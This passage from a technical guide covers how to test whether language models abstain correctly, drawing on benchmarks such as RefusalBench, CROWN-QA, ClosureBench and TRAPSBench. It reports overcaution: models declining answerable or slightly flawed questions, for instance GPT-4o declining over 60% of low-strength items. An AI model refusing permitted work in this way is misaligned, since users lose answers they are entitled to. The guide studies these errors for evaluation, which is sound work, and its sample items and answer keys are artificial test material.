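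SQuAD 2.0 (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) was an early large test of this harder judgement. It added about 50,000 unanswerable questions to an existing reading test, and *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) notes that crowd workers wrote them to look answerable. For example, one asks about the Western Bloc, but its passage is about the Eastern Bloc. Question-answering systems found the human-written questions harder than ones a program had retrieved or generated by rule. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that simple text classifiers were only 51% to 54% accurate on a balanced sample from SQuAD 2.0, so the wording revealed very little about which questions were answerable.

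SQuAD 2.0 can also supply pairs. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) matched 800 answerable questions with unanswerable ones about the same paragraph, taking at most three pairs from any Wikipedia article. This holds the topic fixed, but one question may still be harder to understand than the other.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested whether it matters if unanswerable training examples keep their passages. They trained probes on the internal activations of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, to predict whether a passage answers a question. For some probes, they used SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions with their passages, and for others, the same questions with the passages deleted. They used the same answerable examples for all the probes and tested them all on questions with passages.

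| Model | AUROC, trained with passages kept | AUROC, trained with passages deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.934 | 0.904 |

The probes trained with passages ranked questions better, and adjusting the cut-off between "answerable" and "unanswerable" could not reproduce this advantage. But the difference is modest, and it reversed for some other layers and ways of fitting the probe. Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of related text.

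The researchers then used the probes to decide which of the models' answers to keep. The probes trained with passages kept more correct answers, but they also kept more answers to unanswerable questions. A better overall score can therefore hide a worse abstention rate in probes as well as in models.

### Scoring the pair

Item scoring counts each response separately. Under pair scoring, a model passes only if it answers the original correctly and abstains on the altered version. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that read images, uses the same rule under the name "dual accuracy".

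Suppose a model abstains at random half the time and is right whenever it answers. It passes 50% of the items but only 25% of the pairs, because it has to answer the original and abstain on the altered version, each with probability ½. If each set also includes a version with an unneeded piece removed, which the model should still answer, it passes only 12.5% of the sets. A model that always answers, or always abstains, passes half the items and no pairs.

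As with the branches of a conversation, the separate totals only set limits on how many pairs a model passes. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 originals right and abstains on 80 of the 100 altered versions:

| Result | Fewest pairs passed | Most pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 60 | 80 |
| Only the original right | 20 | 0 |
| Only the altered version right | 20 | 0 |
| Neither right | 0 | 20 |

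Zhang, Peng and colleagues applied pair scoring to 39 open models, using passages with and without the key information. The table shows three of the models, one of them with and without extended thinking.

| Model | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, abstained | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 77% | 77% | 58% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 79% | 72% | 55% |
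| Qwen3.6 27B with extended thinking | 81% | 43% | 34% |

Thinking made Qwen3.6 slightly better at answering and much worse at abstaining, so a test with only answerable questions would have shown an improvement. But thinking helped Qwen3.5 9B, raising the share of pairs it passed from 53% to 64%. In 35 of the 39 results, unsupported answers were substantially more common than needless abstentions.

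A model can also fail a pair by answering the original question incorrectly, even though it was right to attempt it. Gemma 4 made the right choice between answering and abstaining in 70% of pairs, but its score fell to 58% when the answer also had to be correct. Reporting both scores shows how many failures come from wrong answers rather than from poor judgement about when to answer. On passages that deliberately contradicted real-world facts, Gemma 4 answered only 42% of the answerable questions correctly.

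### Deleting one example from a language puzzle

A pair is useful only to the extent that evidence shows the deleted piece was needed. Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tested this kind of deletion in *Load-Bearing Context*, using 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new phrases.

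For each puzzle, the researchers made one version without a randomly chosen example and one without the example that the most questions seemed to depend on. They scored each example j by counting

D(j) = the number of questions that need a word found in example j and in no other example.

In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti*, meaning "is". Two questions need that word, so the example's score is 2. In 46 of the puzzles, at least one example had a score above zero. The other seven were redundant enough that, by this measure, deleting any one example made no difference.

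The researchers told three models to use only the information provided and to write "N/A" for anything they couldn't answer. The table shows how many of the 106 altered puzzles each model abstained on, and then excludes puzzles where the model had also abstained on the original.

| Model | All abstentions | Abstentions only after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 2 |
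| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 21 |

Nine of Claude's 30 abstentions were on the originals, from which nothing had been deleted. Without these controls, all its abstentions would look like responses to missing information. The other 21 were split almost equally between random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), so they didn't follow the damage the researchers had measured.

But these low counts are weak evidence that the models failed to notice missing information. A solver may be able to reconstruct a missing word from parts of other words, and answering is then correct. Majmudar and Filatova call their label an approximation for this reason. The counts are also per puzzle rather than per question, and most deletions affected only some of a puzzle's questions, so the best response was often to decline one or two and answer the rest.

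Another possible explanation is that the models memorized the puzzles and their solutions, which are published online. With all the examples removed, the models still matched the official answers for 15% to 27% of the material on average. Gemini's score on the Cherokee puzzle even rose from 70% to 90% after the deletion of an example it had labeled as necessary. Each version was run only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

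Newly written arithmetic problems avoid both difficulties. TreeCut, a 2025 program that Majmudar and Filatova describe, builds a problem from a tree of quantities and removes one link on the path to the answer. Removing the link makes the problem unsolvable, and because the problem is new, there is no published solution for a model to have memorized.

### Small flaws that should not stop an answer

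Controls with no flaws won't catch a model that abstains over any flaw, however slight, so *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, EACL, March 2026) includes answerable questions with slight flaws. It tested more than 30 models on questions altered in 176 ways. The alterations introduce six kinds of uncertainty at three strengths. A model should answer despite a low-strength flaw and abstain at medium or high strength.

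The single-passage version starts from 100 questions that all the leading models under test had answered correctly. Four language models produced the altered versions, and an item stayed only if all four approved it. A human expert then checked 180 items and accepted 93.1%. The table gives average results for the medium- and high-strength items.

| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Answered anyway | Abstained for the right reason |
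|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The company" could mean the British or the Dutch East India Company | 50% | 31% |
| Contradiction | The text gives revenue as both $10 million and $12 million | 12% | 83% |
| Missing information | The text omits the chief executive's name | 12% | 88% |
| False premise | The question concerns a "Mars division" that doesn't exist | 4% | 53% |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives two salaries | 6% | 8% |
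| Not a factual question | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives only their sizes | 10% | 50% |

RefusalBench's "refusal accuracy" counts an abstention only if the model gives the right reason for it, so it understates how often models abstained. When the level of detail was wrong, models abstained 94% of the time but usually blamed missing information, which is a defensible description of the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy, at 73%. No model reached 50% on a harder version with several documents per question, partly because models answered many more of the unanswerable questions.

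The 536 low-strength items, about a third of the 1,600, measure over-refusal. Models answered only 66% of them on average. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions, so it would have looked outstanding on abstention recall alone, but it declined more than 60% of the low-strength items. Across models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so models that answered fewer unanswerable questions tended to decline more answerable ones.

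These models are now old. Every answerable item contained a flaw, so GPT-4o's 60% doesn't describe its behaviour on ordinary questions. Whether an item is labelled answerable also depends on what counts as a small flaw. If two figures in a text differ slightly, one reader may answer with either and another may ask which is right. Several people should agree that an item is answerable before a test penalizes abstention on it.

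### Tight pairs and natural questions

Tight pairs make it easier to identify the cause of a failure, but they can look artificial. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some realism for this precision. Real users often omit a fact without realizing that it matters, so a question like the one from the dog owner who left out the dog's weight is not much like a word problem with a sentence cut out.

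Natural questions capture such omissions and mistaken assumptions, but the answerable ones may also differ from the unanswerable ones in subject and difficulty. Drawing both from one source, as CREPE does, reduces these differences but doesn't create matched pairs. Wagner's probes reached 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware but only 0.69 to 0.73 on CREPE, so most of their apparent success depended on the test used. CREPE's ordinary questions also showed that a model prompted to check premises challenged sound ones as well as false ones, with 57% false challenges.

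A practical compromise is to base the main score on matched pairs and report a separate score for natural questions from a single source. A model that does well only on the pairs may have learned to spot deletions.

### Hard controls, misleading controls and the mix

If the answerable controls are all easy, they can't show whether a model distinguishes questions it can't solve from questions nobody could solve. Wagner compared models' confidence in their answers, measured by the probability they assigned to the words they generated. For Gemma 2 2B, average confidence on a standardized scale was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers to answerable questions and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable ones. A model that abstained whenever its confidence was low would therefore decline many hard but answerable questions.

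Arora and colleagues found that their trained model abstained on problems beyond its ability, and they point out that AbstentionBench's two classes don't separate these problems from unanswerable ones. A hard control should contain everything needed for the answer but require more work. In the apple problem, the writer could add several deliveries, different crate sizes and a share of spoiled fruit. The tester should record abstentions and wrong answers separately, since only abstentions are over-refusal.

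Other controls should sound unanswerable. The apple problem could read, "Nobody recorded how many apples each crate held, but the 12 crates held 240 apples in all." The answer is still 90, and removing the total makes the problem unanswerable. "On which day of the week will 1 January 2050 fall?" also has an answer, Saturday, even though it concerns the same year as the unanswerable question about the Olympics. A model that abstains at words like "nobody recorded", or at any date in the future, will fail these controls.

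The practitioner's guide *How do we evaluate a model’s ability to express uncertainty* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, but says that variety and difficulty matter more than the exact ratio. Liu and colleagues used equal numbers in their two maths test sets, with 284 of each in one and 300 of each in the other. Matched pairs produce this balance automatically.

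None of these studies establishes the best mix of questions within the answerable half. A reasonable starting point for 100 pairs is 50 ordinary originals, 25 hard ones and 25 that sound unanswerable, each with its own altered version. Half are ordinary so that the test still measures over-refusal in routine use. The tester should report the false abstention rate for each group, and should score the 100 versions that lose an unneeded piece separately, because adding them to the item total would make two-thirds of the test answerable and favour models that always answer.

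## Testing whether a model knows what an observation could have shown

When a number is missing from the apple problem, the model should abstain. But missing information can also support a definite answer. If none of forty office workers reports a fire alarm or carbon monoxide, the model can conclude that the alarm didn't sound, because they would have heard it. It can't rule out carbon monoxide, which people can't see or smell. To test whether a model recognizes this difference, a writer keeps the report the same and changes only whether the observers would have noticed the event.

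### How much silence proves

Failing to observe something is evidence against it only to the extent that we would have observed it if it were there. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the probability, before we hear any report, that an event happened, and d the probability that the observers would report it if it happened. Assume they never report an event that didn't happen.

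Silence can then arise in two ways. Either the event happened and the observers missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or it didn't happen, which has probability 1 − p. The chance that it happened, given silence, is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

P(event | silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

With p = 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that observers would report the event | Chance that it happened, given silence |
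|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% |

A negative result nearly rules out an event if the check detects 95% of cases, but barely changes the event's probability if the check detects only 5%.

Extra observers help only if they could have noticed the event. Suppose each of the forty workers had an independent 10% chance of reporting the alarm. The chance that none of them reported it would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. But none of them can detect the gas, so forty silent workers tell us no more about it than one.

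The starting probability matters too. If p is 1% and d is 5%, the chance that the event happened is still about 1% after silence. "No" is very probably true, but the observation provides almost no evidence for it. A model could answer such an item correctly using only the fact that gas leaks are rare. The writer should therefore choose events that were roughly as likely to happen as not, and ask what the report establishes.

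Indian philosophers had a non-numerical version of this principle about a thousand years before Bayes. Its usual English name is "non-perception of the perceptible". Beaulieu's *Raghunātha on Seeing Absence* explains that followers of the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti held that we infer the absence of a perceptible object (*dṛśya*) from not perceiving it (*anupalabdhi*). Kumārila's school held that we learn of the absence directly through non-perception, given suitable conditions, while later philosophers of the Nyāya school thought that we often see the absence itself, much as we see a colour. The three accounts differ on how we learn that a piano has gone from a room, but all concern objects that we could have perceived.

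### One report from two positions

Here is an item about a warehouse:

> A warehouse has a front door and a back fence. A guard at one cannot see the other. Last night's guard watched the front door for his whole shift. In the morning he truthfully reported that he had seen nobody.

In the second version, he spent the shift watching the back fence. The model answers "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined" to each of three questions.

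| Question | Guard watched the front door | Guard watched the back fence |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone use the front door during the shift? | No | Cannot be determined |
| Did the guard report seeing anyone? | No | No |
| Did the guard take the job mainly for the money? | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |

Only the first question tests whether the model connects the guard's position with what his report can show. The second identifies a model that abstains whenever the guard was looking the wrong way. The third is about a private motive, which no observation in the story could settle, so it identifies a model that treats everything unmentioned as false.

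A model that always gave the same answer to a question, wherever the guard was, could get five of the six cells right. The writer should therefore give credit for the first row only if both answers are right. The answers to "Did anyone climb the back fence?" are the reverse of those in that row, so adding this question keeps a model from learning that watching the front door always means "no".

The procedure for a new item is:

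1. Write a question and a report that doesn't mention the event in question. Keep both fixed.
2. Write two versions of one sentence, alike in length and form. Under one, the observer would have noticed the event, and under the other, he wouldn't.
3. Check "cannot be determined" by telling two stories that fit the text, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't.
4. Check "no" by trying to tell a story in which the event happened. The story should contradict the text.

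Step 4 often exposes a gap between an event happening and someone reporting it. An event produces a report only if it reaches the observers, they recognise it and they mention it. If the example said only that the guard "reported nothing", he might have seen a colleague come in and thought it too ordinary to mention. The wording "truthfully reported that he had seen nobody" rules that out.

Motives work well as unobservable claims if the story contains no behaviour that would reveal them. If the guard had turned down a better-paid job to take this one, readers would have some evidence about his motive and could dispute the answer.

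### Borderline cases

Observability is a matter of degree, but the answer key has only "no" and "cannot be determined". Suppose the guard looked up from a book every few minutes and would have noticed four out of five visitors. If the chance that somebody used the door was 50% before he reported seeing nobody, it is 17% afterward. Readers will disagree about whether that means "no" or "cannot be determined".

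The writer could specify how low the chance that someone visited must be for "no" to be correct. If it must be below 5%, the guard must notice at least 95% of visitors. If it must be below 10%, he must notice about 89%. For a guard who would notice 92%, "no" is therefore correct under the 10% limit but not under the 5% limit, so the intended answer can't be determined unless the model is given the limit.

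A pass/fail test is safest when it uses clear cases and drops items on which several people disagree, but it then doesn't measure finer judgement. Comparison questions can measure some of that judgement. For example, "Which would be stronger evidence that nobody used the door, a report from the guard who read or from one who watched all night?" has a definite answer, even though neither report is perfect.

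### Judging coverage from a description

In a written record, the coverage of the evidence plays the same role as the guard's position. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) built CROWN-QA, the largest test described here, around this idea in *When Absence Is Evidence*. Its synthetic part has 2,500 pairs of items on subjects such as student records, drug warnings and conference proceedings.

In one pair, the question is whether a fictional conference published a paper whose title contains "structured prompt plans". Both versions list the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. One describes the list as the proceedings' "master index", so the correct answer is "no". The other describes it as the "highlights digest", so the correct answer is "unknown".

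A complete list may still be complete for the wrong thing. A full index of the main-track papers can't tell us whether any track had a paper with that title. Min and colleagues write S(q) for what the question asks about and S(E) for what the evidence covers. Given that the evidence doesn't mention the item, "no" is correct only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and

S(q) ⊆ S(E).

Half of the pairs contrast a sufficient source with a partial one, and the other half contrast it with a source that is complete but doesn't cover the whole question (a scope mismatch). The scope mismatches detect a model that answers "no" whenever it sees a word like "complete". The researchers rejected mismatches that were too obvious, such as a list for a different year.

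The evaluation measured two errors. Over-closure is answering "no" when the answer is "unknown", and under-closure is answering "unknown" when the evidence justifies "no". The under-closure rate is the same as the false abstention rate, and the over-closure rate is 100% minus abstention recall. The evaluation also used pair scoring.

Min and colleagues tested three non-flagship models with seven prompts. In the plainest prompt, they asked whether the absence justified a negative answer and offered two labels without explaining them. Each cell in the table gives over-closure first and under-closure second.

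| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| States the rule about coverage | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, with "unknown" if uncertain | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, with a second call to check the answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
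| Describe both scopes before judging | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 25% / 4% | 18% / 7% | 40% / 2% |

With the plain prompt, all three models made the over-closure error more often, and they passed only 43%, 48% and 23% of the pairs.

Several prompts reduced one kind of error but increased the other. When Qwen checked its answers, over-closure fell from 27% to 9%, but under-closure rose from 13% to 42%, so it passed fewer pairs.

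When the prompt included the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed 68%, 80% and 71% of the pairs, well above their scores with the plain prompt. Min and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about some prompts when they conclude that prompting redistributes these errors without removing them. The remaining failures depended heavily on how the item conveyed its coverage. The next table shows the share of pairs passed with this prompt, for the pairs that contrast a complete source with a partial one.

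| How the item conveys coverage | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States it ("this is the complete list") | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Paraphrases it ("the official registry of all...") | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Implies it by the type of source ("master index", "highlights digest") | 9% | 15% | 6% |
| Mentions a complete source, which may not be the one shown | 33% | 76% | 62% |

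Once the models had the rule and room to reason, they could apply it when told plainly whether a source was complete. They failed when they had to infer from a source's name that it was partial. On these implied items, they answered correctly for 92% to 99% of the complete sources but only 7% to 22% of the partial ones, so they were treating nearly every list as complete.

Borderline items may explain some of these failures, but they can't explain most of them. The four kinds of partial source are an "activity feed", an "update bulletin", a "highlights digest" and a "briefing summary". An activity feed might well show everything that happened. Min and colleagues took the labels from the settings of the program that generated the items, and inspected only a sample by hand. But the models were right only 22%, 30% and 11% of the time even on the highlights digest, whose name implies that it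 leaves things out.

Another result supports this. Two of the prompts made the model describe the scope of the question and the coverage of the evidence before judging. Min and colleagues examined the wrong responses to the version without step-by-step reasoning and found that the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence (50% of Qwen's errors, 45% of Haiku's and 72% of Gemma's).

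CROWN-QA also has 533 sets of three items based on real documents, 266 from conference proceedings and 267 from drug labels. One set asks whether the "Warnings and Precautions" section of the label for atropine contains the exact phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees the whole section, a single subsection or the label's highlights, and none of these contains the phrase. The results for the proceedings, again with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, were:

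| Titles shown | Correct answer | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All titles from both collections in the question | No | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| All titles from one of the two | Unknown | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Some titles from both | Unknown | 67% | 28% | 3% |

The models again did worst with partial lists. They did much better with the highlights of the drug labels, getting 85% to 100% right. Those highlights carry a notice that they don't include all the information needed to use the drug.

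With the rule but no reasoning, Qwen answered "unknown" to every item about the proceedings, so it scored 100% on items with either kind of insufficient evidence and 0% on items with complete evidence.

Permissions can also limit what a model sees. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) contains 72 tasks in which an AI agent works from documents that its user is allowed to read, while other relevant documents may be off limits. In one task, the visible documents suggest that a company can cautiously go ahead with a deal, but a restricted annex reveals an uninsured liability. One visible document mentions that it excludes restricted material, so the agent has a fair chance to notice the gap.

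The benchmark records three agent errors separately: treating incomplete evidence as complete, treating complete evidence as incomplete, and failing to name what is missing. Preliminary results for five models show why the separation helps. On the tasks about business deals, a Claude Opus model and Llama 3.1 8B both avoided presenting incomplete evidence as complete, but the Opus model's answers scored 0.68 out of 1 and Llama's scored 0.42.

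### Following a stated rule about gaps

If the writer states how to treat missing facts, the model does not have to infer coverage. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gave each of 320 scenarios three such rules. Two are the open-world and closed-world readings. The third, the local rule, treats a missing fact as false if it concerns a property that the prompt lists as complete, and as unknown otherwise.

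In one scenario, a software service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. A particular service has passed its tests, but the prompt doesn't indicate whether it has approval. The question is whether this service may go into production.

| Rule for missing facts | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Open world | Unknown |
| Closed world | False |
| Local, with "may go into production" on the list of complete properties | False |

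A model with good overall accuracy may still be ignoring the rule. In 128 scenarios, the facts settle the question, so the answer is the same under all three rules. A program could get all 384 items from these scenarios right and treat every missing fact in the other scenarios in one fixed way. It would then get half of the remaining 576 items right, for a total of 672 out of 960, or 70%. But it would not get all three versions right in any of the 192 scenarios where the rule changes the answer. Belardinelli and colleagues call the share of these scenarios with three right answers "core switch accuracy", and the program's would be 0%.

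The table compares the two measures for six models. The last two columns split the items under the local rule by whether the property in question was on the complete list.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Core switch accuracy | Local rule, listed (false) | Local rule, not listed (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 96% | 78% | 57% | 100% |
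| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 77% | 62% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 69% | 50% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80% | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 18% | 5% | 52% |

Llama 4 Scout scored about the same overall as the fixed program. Maverick's near-perfect score suggests the items are clear. Maverick also beat several newer models, so the test doesn't simply measure general ability.

The middle three models made the opposite error from the models in CROWN-QA. They always treated unlisted properties as unknown, but they often treated listed ones the same way, so they abstained when the prompt justified "false". In the production example, a model may reason that because the approval is unknown, the permission must be too, although the prompt says that a missing permission counts as false. The contrast with CROWN-QA shows that a model's results on one format may not carry over to the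 other. The two benchmarks used different models and very different prompts, so we can't tell from them which error is more common in general.

Models made the same mistake in an extension of the test, where they had to decide whether to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When missing facts counted as false and the right decision was to deny, every model except Maverick asked for more information at least 21% of the time, and Scout did so 46% of the time.

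Another extension resembles the retraction tests. In a conversation of three turns, the facts stay the same while the list of complete properties changes:

1. No property is complete, so the answer is "unknown".
2. Every property is complete, so the answer becomes "false".
3. The list gets shorter. In half of the conversations, it still includes the property in question, so the answer should stay "false".

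All six models changed their answers at least 99% of the time when they should have. But when the third turn left the relevant property on the list, Scout wrongly went back to "unknown" in 97% of the conversations, Mistral Small in 79% and Mistral Medium in 33%. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 4% and Maverick in none. This is the same mistake as withdrawing the library conclusion after news of a strike at the swimming pool.

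Belardinelli and colleagues generated all the scenarios from templates, with facts and rules in a semi-formal layout. The scores therefore measure how well models follow explicit instructions about gaps, and users rarely give such instructions.

Even an explicit rule can leave the answer open if it doesn't define "not". Take two rules: e is true if f is not true, and f is true if e is not true. Either e is true and f is false, or the reverse. Whether e counts as true depends on which of several standard readings we use:

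| Reading | Is e true? |
|---|---|
| Credulous: true if it holds in at least one consistent solution | Yes |
| Skeptical: true if it holds in every consistent solution | No |
| Well-founded: undefined if the loop supports neither value | Cannot be determined |
| Negation as failure: false if an attempt to prove it fails | The attempt never ends |

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, put 120 sets of rules into English, 90 of them with loops, and used solvers to compute the answer under each reading. They then asked six models for the answer under each reading separately. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every item right. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored at least 98% on three of the readings but 81% on the well-founded one, mostly because it answered "false" when the correct answer was "undefined". Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between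 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading.

The open models also changed their answers in 54% to 67% of cases when Bao and colleagues reordered the rules, which does not affect the logic. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 1% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

Some of the open models' correct answers were probably accidents. A loop of three such rules has no consistent solution. The correct answer under the skeptical reading is then "yes", because a claim about every solution is trivially true when there are none. Two open models answered "yes" to 23 and 25 of the 30 skeptical items with such a loop. On the same 30 sets of rules under the credulous reading, where the correct answer is "no", they got only 3 and 2 right. They probably followed the chain of rules to "yes" without noticing the loop.

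Bao and colleagues also asked the questions without naming a reading. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer as each other on all 120 items, stating a value only if a consistent solution existed and all consistent solutions gave that value. This policy is reasonable but matches none of the four readings, so a test writer who doesn't name a reading but grades by one of the four would mark some of these answers wrong. The perfect scores come from rule sets of a single size, and larger or more complicated ones could be harder.

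### Events hidden from view

A written item describes the observer's view. In a video, the model must work out for itself what it could and couldn't see. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, used a physics simulator to make 1,404 matched pairs of four kinds:

- In 202 pairs, a wall hides the outcome in one of the two videos.
- In 500, one video stops before an unpredictable process, such as a tumbling die, has finished.
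- Another 202 reuse the unobstructed videos but ask about a detail that no viewer could observe in them.
- The last 500 keep the complete video but ask a question with a false premise, for instance about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

The third kind is the visual counterpart of the guard's motive. The table shows how often 16 models abstained when the prompt didn't mention abstention.

| Why the item is unanswerable | Median model | Range |
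|---|---|---|
| A wall hides the outcome | 12% | 0–24% |
| The detail is unobservable even in the full view | 17% | 2–46% |
| The video stops too early | 8% | 0–60% |
| The question has a false premise | 57% | 9–82% |

Pramono and colleagues report that models detect impossible questions about four times as readily as missing visual evidence. Most of that difference comes from questions with false premises, many of which the model can spot from the question alone. When the question had no false premise but asked for an unobservable detail, the models did only slightly better than when a wall blocked the view.

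A second prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Averaged over the four kinds of pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention recall rose from 30% to 83%, while its false abstention rate rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. GPT-5 Pro's recall rose from 18% to 64%, with false abstentions still below 2%. As in AbstentionBench, the models evidently detected more gaps in the evidence than they acted on. For a small open model, Gemma 4 E4B, recall rose from 43% to 76%, but false abstentions rose from 3% to 26%. Much of its gain therefore came from greater caution in general.

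The benchmark's own score penalizes such caution. It multiplies accuracy on the answerable items by the gap between the two abstention rates:

score = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention rate).

A model that always abstains, or never does, scores 0. The best score was 0.29 with the ordinary prompt and 0.57 with the prompt that invited abstention. Newer models may do better.

The internal activations of three small open models suggest that models often detect when a view is blocked and answer anyway. Pramono and colleagues trained probes to tell answerable from unanswerable items on one kind of pair and tested them on another, because a probe trained and tested on the wall scenes could succeed just by detecting a wall. The probes mostly did well, with an AUROC of up to 0.91 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and they did about as well when the researchers used only items on which the model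 had made up an answer. However, some probes transferred poorly, and the researchers report only the best layer for each transfer, which inflates the results.

They also steered Qwen3-VL-8B towards abstention on videos with a visible outcome. Steering raised its abstention rate from 11% to 54% with the prompt that invited abstention, but only from 0% to 1% with the ordinary prompt. The ordinary prompt suppressed abstention much less in the Gemma model and not at all in the third model.

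A tester without access to a model's activations can use a second prompt, as with the train problem, to tell whether the model failed to notice a gap or noticed it but failed to act on it. For both versions of the warehouse item, the second prompt would be, "If someone had used the front door, would the guard have seen them?"

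## Setting the answer format and grading pass or fail

The warehouse item lists three answers for the model to choose from. A tester could instead accept only "yes" or "no", or let the model reply in its own words. The format determines whether the model can abstain, how strongly the prompt suggests abstaining, and whether someone has to interpret the response.

### One question in three formats

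In one version, the guard watched the back fence all night and truthfully reported that he had seen nobody. The correct response to "Did anyone use the front door during the shift?" is to abstain.

| Format | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Which way the model leans when it has to answer | Whether it noticed that the report doesn't settle the question |
| Yes/no/cannot be determined | Whether it recognizes the gap when the prompt lists that possibility | Whether it would have raised the gap by itself, and for what reason |
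| Free text | Whether it raises the gap by itself, and the reason it gives | Nothing in the response, but a grader may misread it |

If the only options are "yes" and "no", every answer to this version is wrong, so the format suits only the answerable version, in which the guard watched the front door. A tester can avoid this problem by asking about the evidence, as with the library item. "Does the guard's report show that nobody used the front door?" has the answer "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. But this wording draws attention to the link between the report and the claim, which is a bigger hint than a third option. Random guessing also succeeds more often with two options, passing a quarter of the pairs compared with a ninth with three.

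Running the item both with a list of possible answers and in free text shows whether a model can recognize that information is missing and whether it says so unprompted. A model that chooses "cannot be determined" from the list but writes "No, the guard saw nobody" in free text does only the first. Free text better predicts how a model will respond to users, who seldom list the possible answers.

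### How much a listed option changes abstention

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, measured the effect of offering "Unknown" as an extra answer in the prompt. In the October 2026 version, they gave three models 1,000 logic questions from two datasets, FLD and FOLIO. For each question, the model had to decide from a set of premises whether a conclusion was true or false. The correct answer was always one of those two, so every abstention was an over-refusal.

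| Model | FLD accuracy, without and with "Unknown" | FLD abstention | FOLIO accuracy, without and with "Unknown" | FOLIO abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% / 53.0% | 42.4% | 87.0% / 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% / 23.2% | 69.4% | 84.2% / 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% / 54.1% | 38.6% | 88.0% / 79.2% | 15.4% |

When given the option to abstain, the models did so on 34.5% of the questions on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers, where abstention never exceeded 7.4%.

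The wording of the "Unknown" option had little effect on abstention. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 points, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The option's position also had little effect.

Ling and colleagues conclude that the models abstained on questions they could answer. Their main evidence is that the models got about 66% of these questions right once the "Unknown" option was removed. But guessing between "true" and "false" would give 50%. If the models worked out some answers and guessed the rest, they worked out only about a third, since 32% plus half of the remaining 68% makes 66%. Removing "Unknown" also makes the task easier, because the model then knows that the premises settle the question. The option therefore has a real effect, but the models may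 have abstained on many of these questions because they found them difficult. They also chose "Unknown" much more often on questions where it was correct.

Models can also fail to abstain when abstention is a listed option. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct answer from 1,118 ten-option maths questions and let the models either pick one of the remaining nine or write "ABSTAIN". Even when the prompt told them to abstain if no option was valid, nine models picked a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. Not knowing the answer doesn't explain all of these errors, because Claude Sonnet 5 still picked a wrong option 19% of the time on questions it had answered correctly in every run before the deletion.

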